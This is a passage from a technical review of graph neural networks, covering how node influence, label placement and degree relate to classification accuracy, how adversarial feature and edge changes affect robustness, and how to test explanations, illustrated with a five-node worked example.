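The threshold depends on the trained weights. With w = (1, −1, 0), each word would count equally and the threshold at t would be 1/2. The margin at t would then be −3/36, so the model would misclassify t, although t's share would be the same as before. It would also classify node a correctly, even though a's share is zero, because a's own word would outweigh the influence of b.

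The prediction depends on the words as much as the weights, because a neighbour of the right class doesn't help if its words indicate the wrong class. For example, giving b the words of d changes the prediction at t but not the share.

### Label influence

Wang and Leskovec connect same-class influence to classification through label propagation. In each round, every node takes the average of its neighbours' labels, and then the labelled nodes return to their original labels. The label influence of a labelled node u on an unlabelled node v is the derivative of v's label after k rounds with respect to u's label.

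This influence is also a sum over walks from v to u, but it differs from the random-walk score in two ways. First, it includes walks of every length up to k, because u sends out its original label again in each round. Second, it leaves out any walk that passes through a labelled node before its last step, because that node's label is fixed and the node doesn't pass on what it receives.

Suppose only a and c have labels in the example. After two rounds, the label influence of a on t is 1/3 from the one-step walk plus 1/9 from the walk that first stays at t, or 16/36 in total. The influence of c on t is 3/36. Label propagation therefore wrongly assigns t to class B, while the linear model uses the words and classifies t correctly.

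Their Theorem 2 relates label influence to feature influence, for which they use the norm of the expected Jacobian. If β is the fraction of unlabelled nodes and $\tilde I_f(v,u;j)$ is the normalised feature influence after j layers, the theorem states that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[I_l(v,u;k)\big]=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta^{\,j}\,\tilde I_f(v,u;j)$$

The proof uses the ReLU assumption of Xu and colleagues, which makes each term a random-walk score. It also assumes that whether a node has a label does not depend on whether other nodes do. A walk of length j then has probability $\beta^j$ of containing only unlabelled nodes before its end.

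That last step holds only if the j nodes are all different and the target's own status is also random. Neither condition holds in the example. With two of five nodes labelled, β is 3/5, and the formula gives 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.30 for the influence of a on t. The actual value is 0.44, whichever of the other three nodes have labels. The formula discounts the walk that stays at t as if it had passed through two nodes of unknown status. It also counts the walk that reaches a and stays there, even though label propagation blocks that walk. Because Wang and Leskovec include self-loops, walks often revisit nodes, so the theorem is better read as an approximation than as an equality.

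Their Theorem 3 states that the total label influence on a node from its own class is proportional to the probability that label propagation classifies the node correctly. In the example, the probability of A at t is 3/19, which is the influence of c divided by the total influence. The proof treats this total as a constant, although it can vary between nodes and when the edge weights change. The theorem also applies only to label propagation. A GCN may still misclassify a node with high same-class influence, because its output also depends on the words and trained weights.

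### Training the edge weights to favour same-class influence

Wang and Leskovec use these results to design a network with trainable edge weights. Its training objective adds the label propagation error to the usual GCN error, which raises the edge weights on paths between nodes of the same class. Maximising same-class feature influence directly would require computing large Jacobians for many pairs of nodes, which label propagation avoids.

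The combined network was more accurate than a GCN on all five graphs tested, but the gains were small. Accuracy rose from 88.2% to 88.5% on Cora, from 77.3% to 78.7% on Citeseer (another citation graph) and from 93.6% to 94.8% on a graph linking computer scientists who had written papers together. With three runs per result, the uncertainty on Cora was larger than the gain.

A second experiment gives more direct evidence that the labels were responsible. On Citeseer, the researchers varied the fraction of labelled nodes used in the propagation term, and accuracy rose steadily from 75.8% with none to 78.7% with all of them. With none, the network did worse than an ordinary GCN, which they attribute to overfitting of the extra edge weights. Part of the label term's benefit is therefore to make up for the accuracy lost by making the edges trainable.

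In a small social network of 34 people in two groups, multiplying the weights of all same-group edges by ten to increase same-group influence made the two groups' vectors separable by a straight line, even in an untrained GCN. This experiment used the true classes for every edge, which the method has to infer from the available labels on a real task.

### Conflict between labelled nodes

Labelled nodes can also affect accuracy through their position. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, propose that a network learns distorted class boundaries when its labelled nodes lie close to other classes. Their measure, Totoro, uses personalised PageRank to find how strongly each labelled node reaches every other node, and then looks for overlaps between classes. With P for the matrix of PageRank scores and $C_j$ for the labelled nodes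 of class j, the conflict at a labelled node v is

$$T_v=\sum_x P_{vx}\sum_{j\neq y_v}\frac{1}{|C_j|}\sum_{i\in C_j}P_{ix}$$

The first factor is large for nodes that v strongly influences, and the second is large for nodes that the average labelled node of another class strongly influences. The product is therefore largest when both strongly influence the same nodes. Dividing by $|C_j|$ prevents a class from creating more conflict just because it has more labelled nodes.

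Chen and colleagues drew 50 random training sets, trained a GCN on each, and compared its performance with the total conflict of the set. The correlation was −0.618, so conflict accounted for about 38% of the variation in performance in a linear fit. Because this result compares whole training sets, it does not show that the network misclassifies the nodes where the influence of different classes overlaps.

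Their second method, ReNode, ranks the n labelled nodes from the lowest conflict to the highest and gives each one a weight in the training objective:

$$w_v=w_{\min}+\tfrac12\,(w_{\max}-w_{\min})\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{rank}(v)}{n}\Big)$$

Nodes with low conflict therefore count more in training. This weighting doesn't change the graph or the averaging rule, so any gain must come from differences in the network's trained parameters.

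The example shows a weakness of the ranking. If every node except t has a label, the averaging weights are those of a GCN, and the return probability is 0.2, the conflict is 0.12 at c, 0.13 at a, 0.19 at d and 0.20 at b. With limits of 0.5 and 1.5, ReNode would give a weight of 1.00 to a and only 0.50 to b, even though a's only neighbour, t, belongs to the other class and two of b's three neighbours share b's class. The measure misses the conflict between a and t because t has no label. The GCN weights also increase the scores of nodes with many links. With a plain average, b would have less conflict than d.

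Reweighting improved weighted F1, which balances missed and false assignments in each class, in 29 of the 30 combinations of six architectures and five graphs. For a GCN, the score rose from 79.1 to 79.8 on Cora and from 74.6 to 76.1 on PubMed. The largest gain for any architecture was 2.7 points. On Cora training sets with especially high conflict, the GCN gained 2.2 points. This larger gain supports the idea that conflict was part of the problem, although training sets with more room for improvement might benefit more from any good change in the weights.

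A same-class share is less clear when nodes can have several labels, such as proteins with several functions. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Label Node Classification with Label Influence Propagation*, compute the size of the influence between two nodes with personalised PageRank, then give it a sign for each pair of labels. A node that has label A but lacks label B counts against B at the nodes it reaches. Their method weights each label using these signs and a separate measure of how labels interact in training. The full method improved the average ranking score (AUC) by 3.06% and 3.42% in two test settings, but these results don't show how much PageRank contributed.

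### Accuracy and the number of links

Nodes with few links are often harder to classify. *Investigating and Mitigating Degree-Related Biases in Graph Convolutional Networks* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2020) trained GCNs on Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and Reddit (a graph of online posts) and plotted the error rate against degree. Among nodes with few links, the error rate fell markedly as degree rose. The curves are less reliable at high degrees. Only 3.55% of Cora's nodes (about 96 documents) have a degree of 11 or more, and they are spread over many degrees.

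To explain this pattern, Tang and colleagues add up the feature influence between a node and all the labelled nodes. Their theorem states that, in an untrained GCN, a node with more links always has a higher total. They describe the score as a node's influence on the training of the labelled nodes, but their formula differentiates in the opposite direction. This doesn't affect the result here, because under the assumption about ReLUs, the GCN's symmetric averaging makes the influence equal in both directions.

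The proof also assumes that the neighbours of every node are close to a random sample. The influence then grows with the square root of the number of links, because more walks start at a node with more neighbours. In a particular graph, a node with fewer links can still receive more influence, depending on where the labelled nodes are. If a and c are the labelled nodes in the example, the two-step totals with GCN weights are 0.44 for t and 0.38 for b, although b has more links. The theorem describes an average tendency and does not directly cover accuracy after training.

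Tang and colleagues also found that high-degree nodes were much more likely to have a labelled neighbour. When a node has a labelled neighbour, its features affect the training loss, so the network adapts to them. A node with many links also averages over more neighbours, which reduces the effect of any one misleading document. A correlation between degree and accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

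Their remedy gives the network different weights for nodes of different degrees and adds estimated labels for unlabelled nodes. With labels for 0.5% of Cora's nodes, it raised accuracy from 35.9% to 53.6%. With 4%, the gain was smaller, from 75.7% to 81.1%. An earlier method, M3S, also adds estimated labels but does not treat nodes differently by degree. It reached 50.3% with 0.5% of nodes labelled and 78.8% with 4%. The two methods differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that much of the improvement came from the estimated labels.

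### Networks with adjustable reach

If the wrong mixture of influence causes errors, a network that can adjust its mixture should make fewer of them. In 2018, Xu and colleagues tested this idea with jumping-knowledge networks, which let each node combine the outputs of several layers. On Cora, the max-pooling version reached 89.6% accuracy with six layers, compared with 88.2% for a two-layer GCN and 87.7% for a three-layer attention network. Each model's depth was the one from one to six layers that performed best on validation data.

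The difference of 1.4 points is about eight documents in a test set of 542. The results come from three random splits, with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.7 points. The researchers trained on 60% of the nodes, so the accuracies are not comparable with those of models trained on the usual 140 labelled documents.

Xu and colleagues conclude that combining local and distant information helps on Cora, but their other results give this explanation less support. On Citeseer, the best jumping-knowledge network had only one layer and still beat the two-layer GCN, with 78.3% accuracy to 77.3%, so its gain can't have come from a longer reach. On Cora, the version that uses an attention mechanism to choose between layers reached 85.8%, which was lower than the GCN's accuracy.

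The benefit also depends on the network the connections are added to. On protein interaction graphs, choosing between layers raised the score of GraphSAGE, which averages over a sample of neighbours, from 0.690 to 0.818. The score of an attention network on the same graphs hardly changed, rising from 0.968 to 0.969. In later tests by Wang and Leskovec, a jumping-knowledge network did worse than a GCN on PubMed and on both co-authorship graphs. None of these comparisons measured accuracy separately for nodes whose influence became more or less concentrated in their own class, so they can't show that a better mixture of influence corrected the errors.

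### Gains from learned graphs

Graph structure learning changes the influence pattern more directly, by learning which edges the network should use. Bilevel methods do this in two nested loops. The inner loop trains the network's weights for several steps on the current graph, and the outer loop changes the graph to reduce the error on validation data. Researchers usually credit the improvement to the new graph, and one suggested reason is that it relieves over-squashing by providing better paths between distant nodes.

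Kim and Jang (2026), in *Bilevel Graph Structure Learning, Revisited*, tested this by keeping the inner loop and switching off the changes to the graph. For node classification they used LDS, a 2019 method that learns a probability for each edge. On Cora, accuracy was 81.10% with ordinary training, 81.71% with the inner loop alone and 82.75% with the full method. On Citeseer, the figures were 69.28%, 71.13% and 73.53%. The training procedure, without any change to the graph, thus accounted for 37% of the gain on Cora and 44% on Citeseer. The Cora percentage is uncertain because the total gain was small and the inner loop's share was only marginally significant.

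They then measured how strongly nodes at each distance affected one another on the original graph and on the learned one. The table gives the average size of the Jacobian.

| Distance | Cora, original | Cora, learned | Citeseer, original | Citeseer, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 141.0 | 40.1 | 317.1 | 281.4 |
| 2 | 14.6 | 2.7 | 53.7 | 48.0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

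If the learned graph relieved over-squashing, sensitivity to distant nodes should rise. On Citeseer, it fell slightly at every distance. On Cora, average sensitivity rose at distance 4, but the median was zero at every distance, so a few pairs of nodes produced the increase. LDS had removed most of Cora's original edges and added a few long ones. These results don't support the idea that the gains came from relieving over-squashing.

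The learned graph still contributed more than half of the improvement in both cases. Kim and Jang suggest that it has edges where they help to distinguish the classes. This would fit the idea of same-class influence, but they did not measure the share of influence by class. They also randomly moved between 10% and 75% of Cora's edges before training. The learned graph's contribution rose from 0.56 to 5.37 percentage points as more edges were moved, which shows that the method can correct a bad graph.

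Their traffic forecasting experiments show that inferring causes from influence profiles is risky. On one road network, nearby sensors had 44 times as much effect as distant ones after ordinary training. The inner loop alone reduced this ratio to 26 without changing the graph, and the full method reduced it to 22. Most of the change in the profile therefore came from training the weights differently, which also improved the forecasts. Someone who compared only ordinary training with the full method might have credited the better forecasts to the learned graph's longer reach.

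### Separating influence from degree, labels and features

Changing one factor at a time separates the effect of the labelled nodes' positions from the effect of the graph's structure. Sun, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Position-aware Structure Learning for Graph Topology-imbalance by Relieving Under-reaching and Over-squashing*, generated a graph of 3,000 nodes in four classes and drew the labelled nodes at random ten times. The accuracy of a GCN differed by up to 15.42% between the draws. When they kept the same labelled nodes and changed the links between the classes, accuracy differed by up to 26.26%. Either factor alone can therefore have a large effect. The two figures don't show which factor matters more in real graphs, because each figure depends on how widely the experiment varied that factor. Changing the links between classes also changes homophily.

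Feature quality needs a different control, which is to classify the same groups of nodes with a model that ignores the links. If documents with typical words also tend to cite their own class, that model's accuracy will also rise with the same-class share. In the tests by Wang and Leskovec, a logistic regression that used only each document's own words reached 86.0% accuracy on PubMed, against 87.2% for a GCN. On Cora, the figures were 77.3% and 88.2%. Influence from neighbours can therefore explain much more of the accuracy on Cora than on PubMed.

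To hold degree fixed, a researcher can exchange the ends of two edges, which changes which nodes influence each other but leaves every node with the same number of links. In the example, replacing t–a and b–c with t–c and b–a makes nodes a and c trade places. The same-class share at t rises from 10/23 to 17/23, and the margin rises from 17/36 to 45/36. With the weights (1, −1, 0), the margin rises from −3/36 to 11/36, and the model now classifies t correctly.

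The exchange does not change the words, the trained weights or the numbers of links, so the different pattern of influence must have changed the prediction. However, the exchange also raises the local homophily at t from 1/2 to 1. Testing whether influence from two hops away matters independently of local homophily would require exchanging edges farther from t, so that t keeps both of its neighbours, without retraining the network.

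## Using influence to explain robustness to altered inputs

A prediction is robust if it stays the same when the input changes slightly. Influence scores should help to explain which predictions are robust, because they measure how strongly a change at one node affects another. But a change flips a prediction only if its effect exceeds the prediction's margin, so influence scores alone can't determine which predictions are robust. Most of the evidence comes from work on adversarial attacks, in which researchers deliberately alter a few nodes or edges to cause errors. These experiments test whether altering the nodes with the highest influence scores causes the most errors.

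### One target or the whole graph

The random-walk scores for one target form a row of the matrix $P^k$. Adding up a column instead gives the total influence of one source on all targets, including itself:

$$I_i=\sum_j \big(P^k\big)_{ji}$$

The table gives the two-step scores for all pairs in the five-node example, with the score of A minus B at each target.

| Target | A minus B | Source t | Source a | Source b | Source c | Source d |
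|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0.47 | 0.361 | 0.278 | 0.194 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| a | 0.08 | 0.417 | 0.417 | 0.167 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 1.48 | 0.146 | 0.083 | 0.396 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| c | 2.13 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| d | 1.13 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Column sum | | 1.17 | 0.78 | 1.51 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Each row adds up to 1, so the column sums add up to the number of nodes. Node b has the most influence on the whole graph, although t and a both have more influence on t than b does. Computing the column sums doesn't require a trained model. NORA also gives each node one score for the whole graph, but it requires a trained model and estimates the effect of deleting the node.

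Changing a node's features does not alter this matrix, but changing an edge does, so scores computed before an edge change may no longer apply.

### Influence and margin together

In the linear model, the first word has weight 3, so lowering its feature value by δ at source i lowers the score of A minus B at target j by $3\delta\,(P^2)_{ji}$. If features can take any value, the prediction at t flips once the change exceeds 17/30 at a, 17/21 at b or 17/9 at c. Fewer changes are possible if the features must represent actual words. Removing the first word is a change of 1, which is enough to flip t at b but not at c. Document a doesn't contain the word.

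Nodes a and c have almost equal column sums, but lowering the first feature by 1 at a changes the predictions at t and a, while doing the same at c has no effect on any prediction. Most of a's influence falls on t and a, which have small margins, while most of c's falls on b and c, which have large margins.

The effect of a change also depends on the nodes' true classes. Nodes a and d belong to class B, so lowering the first word moves them towards the correct answer. If each margin is measured in favour of the true class, a change of 1 at c lowers the total margin by 1.56, while the same change at b lowers it by 1.27. Changing c therefore does more damage, although its column sum is about half of b's.

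### How a gradient argument leads to the column sum

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, derived the column sum as an estimate of how much a change at one node would raise the model's loss. They add the same small vector ε to the features of every altered node. Their loss at target j is the highest class score minus the score of the true class, so it is zero when the prediction is correct. By the chain rule, the first-order effect of altering node i is

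$$\Delta_i\approx\sum_j\left(\frac{\partial L_j}{\partial h_j^{(k)}}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial h_j^{(k)}}{\partial x_i}\,\epsilon$$

where $L_j$ is the loss at j and $h_j^{(k)}$ its class scores. The ReLU assumption of Xu and colleagues makes the expected value of the last derivative a walk score times a matrix that is the same for all pairs. A further assumption is that every node has the same class probabilities and the model confuses classes at the same rates everywhere. The derivative of the loss then has the same expected value at every target. What remains is a constant times the column sum of i.

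The assumption about classes is hard to reconcile with homophily. In a homophilous graph, a source mostly reaches targets of one class, and the change in features moves their predictions either all towards the correct class or all away from it. The column sum does not account for this direction, which is why it ranks b above c in the example.

The first-order argument also depends on the choice of loss. This loss is flat wherever the prediction is correct, so the argument covers only targets that the model already misclassifies. For example, raising the first word at b by 1 increases the total loss from 1.21 to 2.83, because the model becomes more confident in its errors at a and d. The change causes no new errors, because the other three nodes belong to A and their predictions move further toward A.

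### Diminishing returns

Ma, Ding and Mei found a similar gap between loss and errors in trained networks. They altered the features of 1% of the nodes in three citation graphs, excluding the best-connected nodes because an attacker on a social network is unlikely to control celebrity accounts. For a GCN on Citeseer, when they chose nodes by column sum, the loss rose almost in proportion to the size of the feature change, so the first-order estimate held over a wide range. Accuracy fell at first but soon levelled off.

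Their explanation is that a target can be misclassified only once, so after one altered node has flipped it, further influence adds to the loss but not to the number of errors. This happens in the example when the first feature falls by 1. Altering b and t, which have the highest column sums, changes four of the five predictions. Altering b and c changes all five, although c has a much lower score than t. With b and t altered, target t receives a combined walk score of 0.56 when 0.16 would have been enough to flip it, while target c receives slightly less than it needs to flip.

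A set function is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if adding a node to a set never increases the function's value more than adding it to a subset of that set. Ma, Ding and Mei prove that the error rate is approximately submodular under two conditions. Nodes must share their vulnerabilities, as they do under homophily, and the change must be large enough that a single altered node usually flips a target. With small changes, the second altered node can add more than the first. For example, if the first feature falls by only 1/2, neither a nor b can flip t alone, but together they can.

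The plain column sum predicted errors poorly. Choosing nodes by this sum lowered accuracy less than choosing them at random in 11 of the 18 combinations of graph, network and selection limit, though some of the differences were within the margin of error. For one jumping-knowledge network on Cora, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 79.3% with nodes chosen by column sum, 70.7% with random nodes and 64.9% with nodes chosen by their number of links.

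A likely reason is that a node can have a high column sum by strongly influencing just a few targets. With one-step walks, a node linked to three others that have no other links has a column sum of 1.75. A node with ten neighbours that each average over 20 nodes has a column sum of only about 0.59, but it influences more than three times as many neighbours. If a small share of influence is enough to flip a target's prediction, the number of targets a node reaches matters more than its column sum.

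To correct for diminishing returns, a greedy version of the method selected nodes one at a time and stopped counting targets that an earlier choice already influenced strongly. It also skipped the neighbours of nodes already chosen. This version lowered accuracy the most in almost all combinations. On Citeseer, it lowered accuracy the most for larger changes while raising the loss the least of all the methods.

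### Robustness as influence maximisation

Ma, Deng and Mei (2021), in *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, put the margin into the calculation directly. Influence maximisation comes from the study of social networks, where the task is to choose a few people who will persuade as many others as possible. Each person has a threshold and gives way once the combined influence exceeds it. For a graph network, target j gives way when

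$$\sum_{i\in S}\big(P^k\big)_{ji}>\theta_j,\qquad \theta_j=\frac{\text{lead of the true class at } j}{\text{shift towards the rival class per unit of walk score}}$$

where S is the set of altered nodes. When the first feature falls by 1 in the example, the threshold at t is (17/36)/3, or about 0.16. The left side describes how strongly the altered nodes reach the target, and the threshold describes how hard that target is to flip.

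This form assumes that the network's output can be replaced with its expected value under random ReLUs, as in the walk theorem. The inequality also holds only if the change favours the rival class. At node a, lowering the first word favours the true class, so more influence corrects the error instead of causing one. With more than two classes, the strongest rival can depend on which nodes change, and the threshold changes with it.

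The thresholds involve the trained weights, so the researchers treat them as random. They prove that the expected number of errors has diminishing returns if small positive thresholds are at least as likely as larger ones. If the thresholds are uniform between −β and α, the expected number is

$$\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}\sum_j\Big[\min\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\big(P^k\big)_{ji},\,\alpha\Big)+\beta\Big]$$

Influence beyond α therefore adds nothing to the total. If α is very large, the cap never applies and the expression reduces to the column sum. The experiments used α = 0.01, so a target counted in full once the altered nodes accounted for 1% of its walk score. At that setting, the formula roughly counts the targets that the chosen nodes reach.

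To check the assumption about thresholds, Ma, Deng and Mei trained 1,000 GCNs on Cora and plotted individual nodes' thresholds across the runs. In most of the plots, larger positive values were rarer, as the proof requires. They acknowledge that the uniform distribution probably differs a good deal from the real one, and that the thresholds of neighbouring nodes are probably not independent.

The table gives the accuracy after feature changes, with the best-connected nodes (roughly 30%) excluded from selection. Betweenness counts how many shortest paths pass through a node.

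| Nodes chosen by | Cora, GCN | Cora, GAT | PubMed, GCN | PubMed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 85.5% | 87.7% | 85.7% | 85.2% |
| PageRank | 80.5% | 81.9% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Column sum | 80.6% | 81.9% | 80.0% | 77.8% |
| Random choice | 78.9% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 75.8% |
| Number of links | 76.3% | 69.2% | 76.9% | 69.8% |
| Betweenness | 74.3% | 66.5% | 78.4% | 72.5% |
| Greedy correction of 2020 | 72.1% | 61.5% | 75.9% | 69.1% |
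| Uniform thresholds | 71.7% | 59.1% | 75.2% | 64.1% |

The threshold method predicted damage better than PageRank, degree and betweenness in all 18 settings. Its advantage over the greedy correction ranged from zero to about five points. All the walk-based methods used four steps, although the networks had different depths, so the exact walk length seems to matter little.

PageRank and the column sum behave alike because PageRank is the average of the personalised PageRank scores that a node receives from all targets. Both measure total influence. The better methods use the same kind of walk scores but limit how much any one target can contribute. Walk scores therefore contain information about robustness, but summing them discards much of it.

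These results describe average damage from one kind of change. The researchers built the vector ε from the features with the largest average loss gradients, taken from the tested model in 2020 and from 20 separately trained models in 2021. A different change could favour different classes and expose other nodes. The capped formula also doesn't use the margin at t, so it can't establish whether the prediction at t would stay the same.

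### Bounds on expected robustness

Attacks show what can go wrong, while a bound limits how much could. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, define a model's vulnerability as the probability that its output moves by more than σ when every node's features may change by up to ε. For a GCN and changes measured by the most affected node, they prove that this probability is at most

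$$\gamma=\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\Big(\prod_l\lVert W_l\rVert\Big)\,\max_u \hat w_u$$

The norm $\lVert W_l\rVert$ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix of layer $l$ can enlarge a vector. The walk sum $\hat w_u$ adds up the averaging weights over all walks from node $u$. In the proof, each layer multiplies the change in the input by at most $\lVert W_l\rVert$ and spreads it according to the averaging weights, and the activation function can't enlarge it.

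Unlike the column sum, the walk sum adds up the influence of every node that can reach one target. With a plain average, it is 1 at every node in any graph, so lowering the first word by δ at all five nodes of the example lowers every margin by exactly 3δ. With GCN weights and two steps, the walk sum is 1.21 at b, 1.07 at t and about 0.87 at the others.

The bound depends more on differences in degree between neighbours than on density. Abbahaddou and colleagues conclude that dense graphs are more vulnerable because they contain more walks, but denser graphs also have smaller averaging weights. If all nodes have the same number of links, the walk sum is 1 whether that number is 2 or 200.

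Stating the bound as a probability also adds little. Suppose the weights and walks together multiply a change by at most 1, with ε = 0.1 and σ = 0.5. The theorem then limits the vulnerability to at most 20%. But the proof already shows that no allowed change moves the output by more than 0.1, which is less than σ, so the true probability is zero. If the multiplier were 10, the theorem would give a limit of 200%, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 100%.

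The researchers' defence, GCORN, applies the result by trying to keep the norms small. During training, it repeatedly adjusts each weight matrix towards the nearest orthonormal matrix, which doesn't lengthen any vector it multiplies. GCORN matches the theorem only loosely, because the theorem uses other norms, which can exceed 1 even for an orthonormal matrix.

In tests with altered features, GCORN had the highest accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons. With strong random noise on Cora, it reached 57.6%, compared with 41.7% for an ordinary GCN. Under a gradient-based attack, GCORN reached 71.1% and the GCN 54.1%. Parseval regularisation, an earlier method that also pushes weights towards orthonormality, reached 55.3% with the noise and 68.6% under the attack, which supports the idea that the weight norms matter. On ogbn-arxiv, GCORN was only about one point more accurate than the GCN under either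 kind of change. None of these comparisons varied the walk sums while holding the weights fixed, so they do not test the part of the bound that depends on the graph.

*Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (Abbahaddou, 2025) adds a defence that revises a trained model's predictions without changing the model, on the assumption that similar inputs should have similar outputs.

### Sensitivity to the weights

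A newer line of theory uses "sensitivity" to mean how much a model's output changes when random noise is added to its trained weights, rather than to mean node influence. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (Liang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether robustness on the training graphs carries over to new graphs. PAC-Bayes bounds address such questions by measuring this sensitivity. If the margins hold up under the noise, the model is less likely to have relied on chance patterns in its training data.

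The Jacobian used here contains the derivatives of the class scores with respect to the weights, not the features. A model with K classes has K outputs, so only K directions of change in each weight matrix affect the output to first order. Earlier bounds counted all directions and contained the factor h log(lh), for l layers of width h, which the new bound replaces with K. For three layers of 64 neurons and seven classes, this factor falls from about 340 to 7, ignoring unspecified constants. The bound on the gap grows with the size of the allowed feature changes and shrinks as the required margin grows.

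The paper covers predictions about whole graphs and reports no experiments. One of its lemmas equates the change in output with its first-order approximation, which isn't exact when several layers of weights change together. The bound can't show, for example, whether t depends too heavily on b, because it has no term for an individual node. Liang, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that it also doesn't distinguish one edge change from another. It allows any change to the edges and uses only the fact that GCN averaging can't increase the overall length of the features.

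### Changing edges instead of features

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, define a node's robustness as the smallest number of added or removed edges that makes the model misclassify it. They argue against tests that allow the same number of changes at every node, because that number can be too small to flip some predictions and larger than necessary for others. Their method raises the limit when a node's prediction survives and lowers it when the prediction flips. It can't try every combination of changes, so the number it finds is an upper bound on the true minimum.

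In the example, t has a robustness of 1, because removing the edge t–b flips it to B. No single edge change flips c, which has a margin of 17/8.

The number of added edges needed to flip a node's prediction depends on its degree, because the model averages over the node and its neighbours. Adding a neighbour to a node with two links moves the average a quarter of the way towards the new neighbour's vector, since the average then covers four nodes. At a node with 99 links, the average moves only 1/101 of the way. In a one-layer model with equal margins, the number of added edges needed therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of nodes in the average. This favours well-connected nodes in a test that allows the same number of changes at every node, but not necessarily in one that allows changes in proportion to degree.

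The effect of changing an edge also depends on the classes of the nodes at its ends. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022) analyse a two-layer linear network like the one in the example, assuming for simplicity that each node's features point towards its own class. They prove that in a homophilous graph, a single edge change can harm a target only by adding a connection to another class or removing one to the target's own class. Many changes that reduce homophily are harmless, however. Changes to the target's own edges do more harm than changes farther away.

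In a graph with low homophily, which changes are harmful depends on the degrees of both nodes. If either node has few links, the harmful changes are the same as before. If both have many, adding a link between nodes of the same class can be harmful, because a well-connected neighbour passes on mostly its own neighbours' features, and in such a graph those come from other classes. For five classes, a target with 10 links and another node with 20, the theorem predicts this reversal when fewer than about 8% of links join nodes of the same class.

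A walk score computed on the original graph doesn't predict these effects. Nodes c and d have the same score at t, 3/36 (about 0.08), but linking c directly to t raises the margin from 17/36 to 1, while linking d to t lowers it to 15/36. Linking d to t also raises d's walk score at t to 0.21. A node with no path to t has a score of zero, but it can still affect the prediction once an edge joins them. If the graph also contained two unlinked documents with only the second word, linking one to t would lower the margin to 1/8, and linking both would flip the prediction.

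Derivatives of the trained model can estimate the effect of adding a missing edge by treating it as an edge of weight zero. But adding an edge is a large change, so the estimate can be inaccurate. For the edge t–d, the derivative predicts that the margin will fall by 1/108, and the actual fall is six times as large. Running the model on the altered graph avoids this error, but there are soon too many possible combinations of changes to test them all.

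Zhu and colleagues also derive a defence, in which a layer keeps a node's own vector separate from the average of its neighbours' vectors and gives it more weight. Edge changes don't alter a node's own features, so the network retains some evidence that an attack on edges can't change. In the best case, networks of this type performed 40% better under attack than standard ones. The defence relies on a node's own features being informative. The features of t contribute nothing to the margin, so removing the edge t–b would still flip the prediction, whatever fixed weight below 1 the layers gave to t's own vector.

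## Testing whether influence scores show the features a model uses

Two models can give every node the same influence score but base their predictions on different words. Suppose a second model for the five-node example has the weights (0, 0, 1) instead of (3, −1, 0), so it uses only the third word, which has no effect in the first model. Both models classify all five nodes as A, and the second model's margin for t is 23/36. The random-walk scores are the same because both models use the same graph and averaging rule. The gradient at each source is its random-walk score times w, so the two models also have the same influence distribution and the same ranking by gradient size.

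### What a score per node leaves out

Input times gradient separates the two models, especially if it lists the contribution of each word instead of adding the words up:

| Node | Random-walk score | Contribution, first model | Contribution, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 13/36 | 0 | +13/36 (word 3) |
| a | 10/36 | −10/36 (word 2) | 0 |
| b | 7/36 | +21/36 (word 1) | +7/36 (word 3) |
| c | 3/36 | +9/36 (word 1) | 0 |
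| d | 3/36 | −3/36 (word 2) | +3/36 (word 3) |

A single score per node doesn't show which of the node's features the model uses. Node b supports the prediction in both models, but the first model relies on b's first word and the second on its third. Even a signed score wouldn't show this difference. An unsigned score also doesn't show the direction of a node's effect. Node d has the same influence score in both models, but it counts against A in the first and for A in the second.

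Scores for single nodes miss combinations as well. Let $x_t$ and $x_b$ be 1 if t and b contain the third word and 0 otherwise, and compare two possible outputs:

$$x_t+x_b-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x_t+x_b-1)$$

When both documents contain the word, both formulas output 1 and have the same derivatives. Removing the word from either document lowers both outputs to 0. Removing it from both documents lowers the first output to −1 but leaves the second at 0. In the second formula, the word in t affects the output only if b contains it too, and no test that changes one node at a time would show this.

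### Changing individual words

To check an explanation, a researcher can change one word that it marks as relevant and one that it marks as irrelevant, while leaving the links in place. Removing the first word from b changes the first model's prediction to B but has no effect on the second model. Removing the third word from t lowers the second model's margin from 23/36 to 10/36 but has no effect on the first model. The test needs both changes because a model that responded to any alteration of b would pass if only the relevant word were changed.

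The second model still chooses A after t loses the third word, because b and d also contain it. Someone looking only at the predicted class might conclude that the word was irrelevant. Measuring the margin avoids this mistake here, but in a non-linear model one piece of evidence can fully replace another, leaving the margin unchanged.

*ZORRO* (Funke, Khosla and colleagues, 2021) searches for relevant nodes and words together. It uses the same fidelity measure as Rathee and colleagues' test on Cora, which replaces everything outside the explanation with random values. The search keeps adding whichever node or word raises fidelity the most, until fidelity passes a threshold such as 0.85 or 0.98. It can then set those nodes or words aside and look for another explanation. Funke and colleagues found that a prediction can have several explanations with nothing in common.

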